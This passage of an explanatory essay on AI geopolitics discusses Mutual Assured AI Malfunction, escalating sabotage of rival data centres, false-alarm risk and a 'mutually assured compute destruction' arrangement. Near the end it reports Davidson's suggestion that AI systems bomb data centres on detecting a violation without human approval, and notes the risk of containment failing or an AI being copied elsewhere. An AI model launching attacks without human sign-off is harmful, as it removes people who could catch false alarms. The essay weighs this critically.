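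Sanctions can take years to work, but a covert project probably needs years too, so sanctions may still be useful if inspectors find the project early. They would also give leaders who doubted the project an argument for closing it. If inspectors find the project late, sanctions will do little. MIRI recognises the danger that other states might then abandon the agreement and join the race, if they still had chips and were not certain they could stop the project.

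### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state could also rely on sabotage from the beginning. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, in which neither side launches a nuclear attack because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, if a state made an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded.

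Rivals could escalate in steps, first spying on the project and then secretly using hackers or insiders to interfere with its training runs. If that failed, they could openly attack the power supply or cooling of its data centres, and finally bomb the data centres themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, so the great powers are already in something like this position.

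Much of MAIM's appeal is that it requires no trust. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary moratorium would last, because each side would fear that the other was continuing in secret. But a state can't sabotage a project it hasn't found. Spies and inspectors good enough to locate a rival's hidden chips would also make a ban fairly safe, and without them MAIM leaves the state as exposed to a covert project as a ban would. MAIM works best against an open race or an exempt military program, which are much easier to see.

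The threat may also encourage rivals to hide their programs. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein's government started a larger nuclear weapons program in secret. A state that expected sabotage could likewise scatter its chips among many small sites or put them underground.

A false alarm is much more dangerous when the response is an attack. The three layers of checks in the earlier example produced a false alarm in 14% of years. If a state attacked after every alarm, and each attack on an innocent rival had a 5% chance of starting a major war, the chance of a war caused by a false alarm would be about 7% over ten years. Attacking only when at least two layers agreed would reduce this to about 0.4%, but the checks would then catch only 35% of real covert projects instead of 78%. The best compromise is probably to inspect after one alarm and use force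 only when the evidence is much stronger.

Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that a rumour could provoke an attack, and that the victim of limited sabotage might mistake it for the start of a war. They want states to tell each other beforehand what they would do at each step, build data centres away from cities, and allow inspections that show what a project is for. Regular contact between officials would also help, because after an alarm, officials who already knew their counterparts could ask for an explanation before anyone recommended an attack. Kokotajlo imagines hundreds of Americans and Chinese working together constantly under Plan A, as the American and Soviet governments did during the Second World War while still spying on each other.

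Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) adds little risk of losing control of AI by itself, and can reduce that risk by stopping dangerous projects. It might increase the risk if a state responded to sabotage by rushing, or if an attack damaged the systems that kept a powerful AI contained. The main risk MAIM creates is war.

### Data centres a rival can destroy

Plan A tries to make sabotage less likely to start a war by arranging it in advance. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that if the deal collapses, he wants to restore the balance that existed before it, so each state would be able to destroy the computing power its rival had added since the deal began.

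Under an arrangement the AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction, the United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival to keep working. If China caught the United States cheating, it could stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres without attacking American soil.

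It threatens the legal AI industry of the state that runs the covert project, which would be worth far more than a small hidden cluster. It would not destroy the project itself, whose chips would be somewhere else. But the extra chips that could otherwise be used in a race would be gone before one began.

Davidson doubts that this would work, for three reasons. The injured state would have to notice the breach within days, because an intelligence explosion with that much computing power could be over in a week. It would then have to destroy the data centres before the cheating state could defend them or copy its AI system elsewhere. A third power would make this harder still. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres might be within reach of China but not of the United States, so the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

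He worries most about whether the injured state would choose to carry out the attack. Under nuclear deterrence, a state holds back from attacking because its rival would retaliate. China would likewise hold back from destroying American data centres, because the United States would then destroy Chinese ones. The attack would also have to include chip factories and robots, or the cheating state could quickly rebuild. By then these might make up most of both economies.

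The deal's collapse would also leave China weaker relative to the United States. In Plan A's figures for 2040, China has a little over half as much computing power as the United States. If both sides lost everything except the older chips they keep in storage, it would have a tenth as much as the United States. China would therefore accept that outcome only if it feared an uncontrolled intelligence explosion more than losing its industry and falling behind. The United States would also lose most of its computing power, but a president who cared mainly about the American lead might regret the collapse less.

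As one remedy, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres as soon as they detect a violation, without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but it would remove the people who might notice that the alarm was false. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was a mistake. The suggestion also conflicts with an agreement that Bessent said the United States and China had reached in Shenzhen, that no major military operation should start without a human involved. Cutting off the encrypted messages automatically would be less drastic, because engineers could turn the chips back on if the alarm proved false.
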